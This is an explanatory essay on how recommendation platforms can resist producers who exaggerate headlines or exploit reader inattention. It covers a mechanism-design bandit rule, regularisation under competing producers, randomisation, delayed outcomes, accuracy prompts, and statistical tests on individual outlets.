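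Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, try to design a learning rule that gives producers a reason not to exaggerate. Each producer has an item whose value after a click is fixed. He chooses its description, and therefore its click rate, in order to get as many clicks as possible. In one version, the platform's benefit from showing the item is:

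benefit = click rate × value − 5 × (click rate − value)²

The second term penalises a mismatch between how attractive the description is and how good the item turns out to be. For an item worth 0.8, the platform does best with a click rate of 88%, which gives a benefit of 0.67.

Knowing every producer's value and click rate wouldn't be enough to get this result. Suppose the second-best item is worth 0.7, so it can offer the platform at most 0.51. The best producer can raise his click rate to 100% and still offer 0.60. A platform that always picks the most beneficial item will keep showing his item, so he loses nothing by exaggerating.

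Kleine Buening and colleagues make exaggeration risky by having the platform commit to the following rule:

1. Show the item that could plausibly have the highest value after a click, given the evidence so far.
2. Record whether the user clicks and, if she does, how valuable the item turns out to be.
3. Calculate a range of plausible figures for the item's click rate and another for its value.
4. Drop the producer permanently if no plausible value would justify any plausible click rate, whether the click rate is too high or too low.
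5. If no producers are left, choose among all of them at random.

The ranges narrow as evidence accumulates. Over 50,000 rounds, a producer whose item is worth 0.8 could keep a click rate of about 98% without the platform dropping him if it showed the item 10,000 times, but he would have to stay below about 92% if it showed the item every time. The platform shows the best producers' items most, and these producers have the most to lose, so they have the most reason to be honest. Producers with worse items can exaggerate more, but this does little harm because the platform rarely shows their items.

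Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the platform's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so with four times as many rounds, the average loss per round is about half as large. They also prove that no other rule could do much better in the worst case.

In simulations, four producers adjusted their click rates after every 50,000 rounds. Under the new rule, the best producer ended up close to the click rate the platform wanted. Under a standard learning rule, all four kept their rates near 100%. The new rule did worse at first because it dropped all the exaggerating producers and had to choose at random.

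In this setting, the platform observes a fair measure of value after every click, so it does not have to guess what users want. On a real platform, that measure might be viewing time or a survey answer, which producers can also learn to influence. A producer could also behave well until the ranges around his figures had narrowed and then change his headlines, or return under a new name after the platform dropped him. The proof assumes that each producer chooses his click rate once, and Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the rule would work against producers who change theirs later.

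### When producers aim at the platform's estimate

Platforms usually regularise their estimates of a user's tastes, which pulls the estimates toward zero so that a few odd clicks can't distort them much. The pull is stronger on topics with less data, so regularisation makes people's tastes look more mainstream than they are.

*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* finds that platforms should generally use less regularisation when producers compete. Suppose a user's taste for a popular topic is 0.8 and her taste for a niche topic is 0.6. The platform has seen her react to nine popular items and one niche item. It multiplies her average reaction to each topic by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of items and λ is the strength of the regularisation. Leaving out random error, the results are:

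| Strength (λ) | Estimated taste, popular and niche | User value, fixed items | User value, producers match the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.72 and 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.38 and 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

If every existing item is purely about one topic, the platform only has to identify a user's favourite topic. Strong regularisation helps by preventing random error from making her appear to prefer a niche topic. If producers can mix topics, they will make exactly what the platform thinks she wants, so any distortion in the estimate will also distort the content.

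The paper tests this by simulating producers on data from real film and video ratings. On the film ratings, the best regularisation strength was 0.8 with fixed items and 0.2 to 0.4 with competing producers. On Amazon video ratings, it was 0.4 to 0.5 with fixed items and 0.1 to 0.3 with competing producers. In simulations of users who mainly liked niche content, low regularisation was best with or without competing producers.

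These producers compete only by making items that match the estimate, which helps users as long as the estimate is roughly right. A producer who can forge engagement would benefit from weaker regularisation. In the example, the platform has only one observation about the niche topic. If someone falsely raises it by 0.4, the estimate rises by 0.4 with no regularisation but by only 0.2 when λ is 1. The result is a good reason for a platform to recheck its regularisation strength, but not to lower it without also checking for fake accounts.

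### Random exposure and delayed outcomes

Platforms can also collect data that producers have less influence over, for example by showing some items at random. This removes the advantage that items get from their past ranking, and platforms often have such data already because they compare new algorithms with random recommendations. But random display doesn't show whether users engage with an item because they want it or out of habit. The two groups of users in the opening example would still engage with 40% of the site's stories if the platform had picked the stories at random.

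Randomising when people see stories could do more. A misinformation producer who follows a feedback strategy gains by publishing false stories when readers are engaging with almost everything. The platform could prevent this by delaying each story for a random time before showing it to a reader. In the earlier example, where false stories drew 69% engagement and true ones 31%, both figures would return to 50% if the delays lasted much longer than the reader's moods. This would work better for health advice than for breaking news, which would be out of date by the time readers saw it.

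Platforms can also use outcomes that take longer to appear, for instance by surveying users the next morning or checking after a month whether a story turned out to be true. It is harder for a producer to write a headline that people are still glad they clicked on the next day than one that just gets clicks.

The delay gives dishonest producers time to profit. If a platform takes 30 days to learn that an account publishes hoaxes, someone can open a new account every 30 days and abandon the old one. The platform could limit how many people see a new account's posts until the first results arrive, but honest newcomers would also wait a month for a larger audience. Delayed outcomes are therefore more useful for checking established producers and auditing a ranking than for deciding how to handle an hour-old post.

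### Prompts that raise attention

A more direct way to separate wanting from habit is to get people to pay more attention and see whether their engagement changes. In the formula at the start, raising attention by some amount changes engagement by that amount times (w − h). So engagement falls if habitual engagement (h) exceeds what users want (w), and rises if it is lower.

Suppose a prompt gets the inattentive users to look properly at 75% of the stories instead of half. Their engagement drops from 40% to 20%, because they want none of the stories they now look at properly. The attentive users were already looking at every story, so their engagement stays at 40%. The platform can now tell apart two groups whose engagement was identical before the prompt.

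The same test could settle whether readers of a misinformation site want its falsehoods. If they prefer the truth but don't check, a prompt should reduce their engagement with false stories and raise it for true ones. If they want falsehoods, it should do the opposite. The platform could measure this by showing the prompt to a random half of readers while giving everyone the same stories.

In *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021) tested such prompts on more than 5,000 Twitter users who had shared links to misinformation sites. They sent each user a private message asking how accurate a single headline was. The users then shared news from somewhat better sources. This supports the idea that many of them cared about accuracy but hadn't been thinking about it, although a question from a stranger might also make people behave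 more responsibly than they would like to.

If prompts become routine, producers can write false stories that still look true after a second glance, or choose claims that nobody can check. They could also switch to true but enraging posts, since a question about accuracy won't make anyone think harder about whether those are worth reading. Users may also stop noticing a prompt they see every day. Occasional prompts to small random groups would probably stay informative for longer, because producers would gain little by preparing for them.

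### Testing one outlet at a time

An outside researcher who can't send prompts can still look for signs that an outlet benefits from inattention by checking whether the stories readers find least plausible get the most engagement. When Stewart and colleagues did this with Facebook data, the average correlation between plausibility and engagement at misinformation sites was −0.11. It's important to compare stories within each outlet because an outlet with millions of followers will get more engagement than a small one regardless of what they publish.

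With 25 stories per site, that study could test misinformation sites as a group but not individually. A correlation based on 25 stories has a standard error of about 0.21, nearly twice the size of the average correlation of −0.11. Averaging over 20 sites reduces the error to about 0.05, which is small enough to detect that correlation. An 80% chance of detecting it at a single outlet would require about 650 stories. Large outlets publish that many in weeks, but rating them all would take thousands of survey answers.

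A negative correlation doesn't show why implausible stories do well, since they may simply be more entertaining. A stronger version of the test would use the order of publication. If the outlet follows a feedback strategy, the share of false stories should rise after its engagement goes up. For the producer in the earlier example, the share would rise by six percentage points for every ten-point increase in engagement. It wouldn't rise at an outlet that publishes false stories at a steady rate because people enjoy them. This version needs fact-checkers' verdicts on individual stories and records of when each story appeared and how quickly readers engaged.

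An outlet could pass the stronger test by ignoring its engagement figures when deciding what to publish, but it would then lose the advantage that feedback gave its false stories. It might instead publish true stories on one site and false ones on another, so that neither site's mixture ever changed, but readers and platforms could then learn much more easily which site to distrust.
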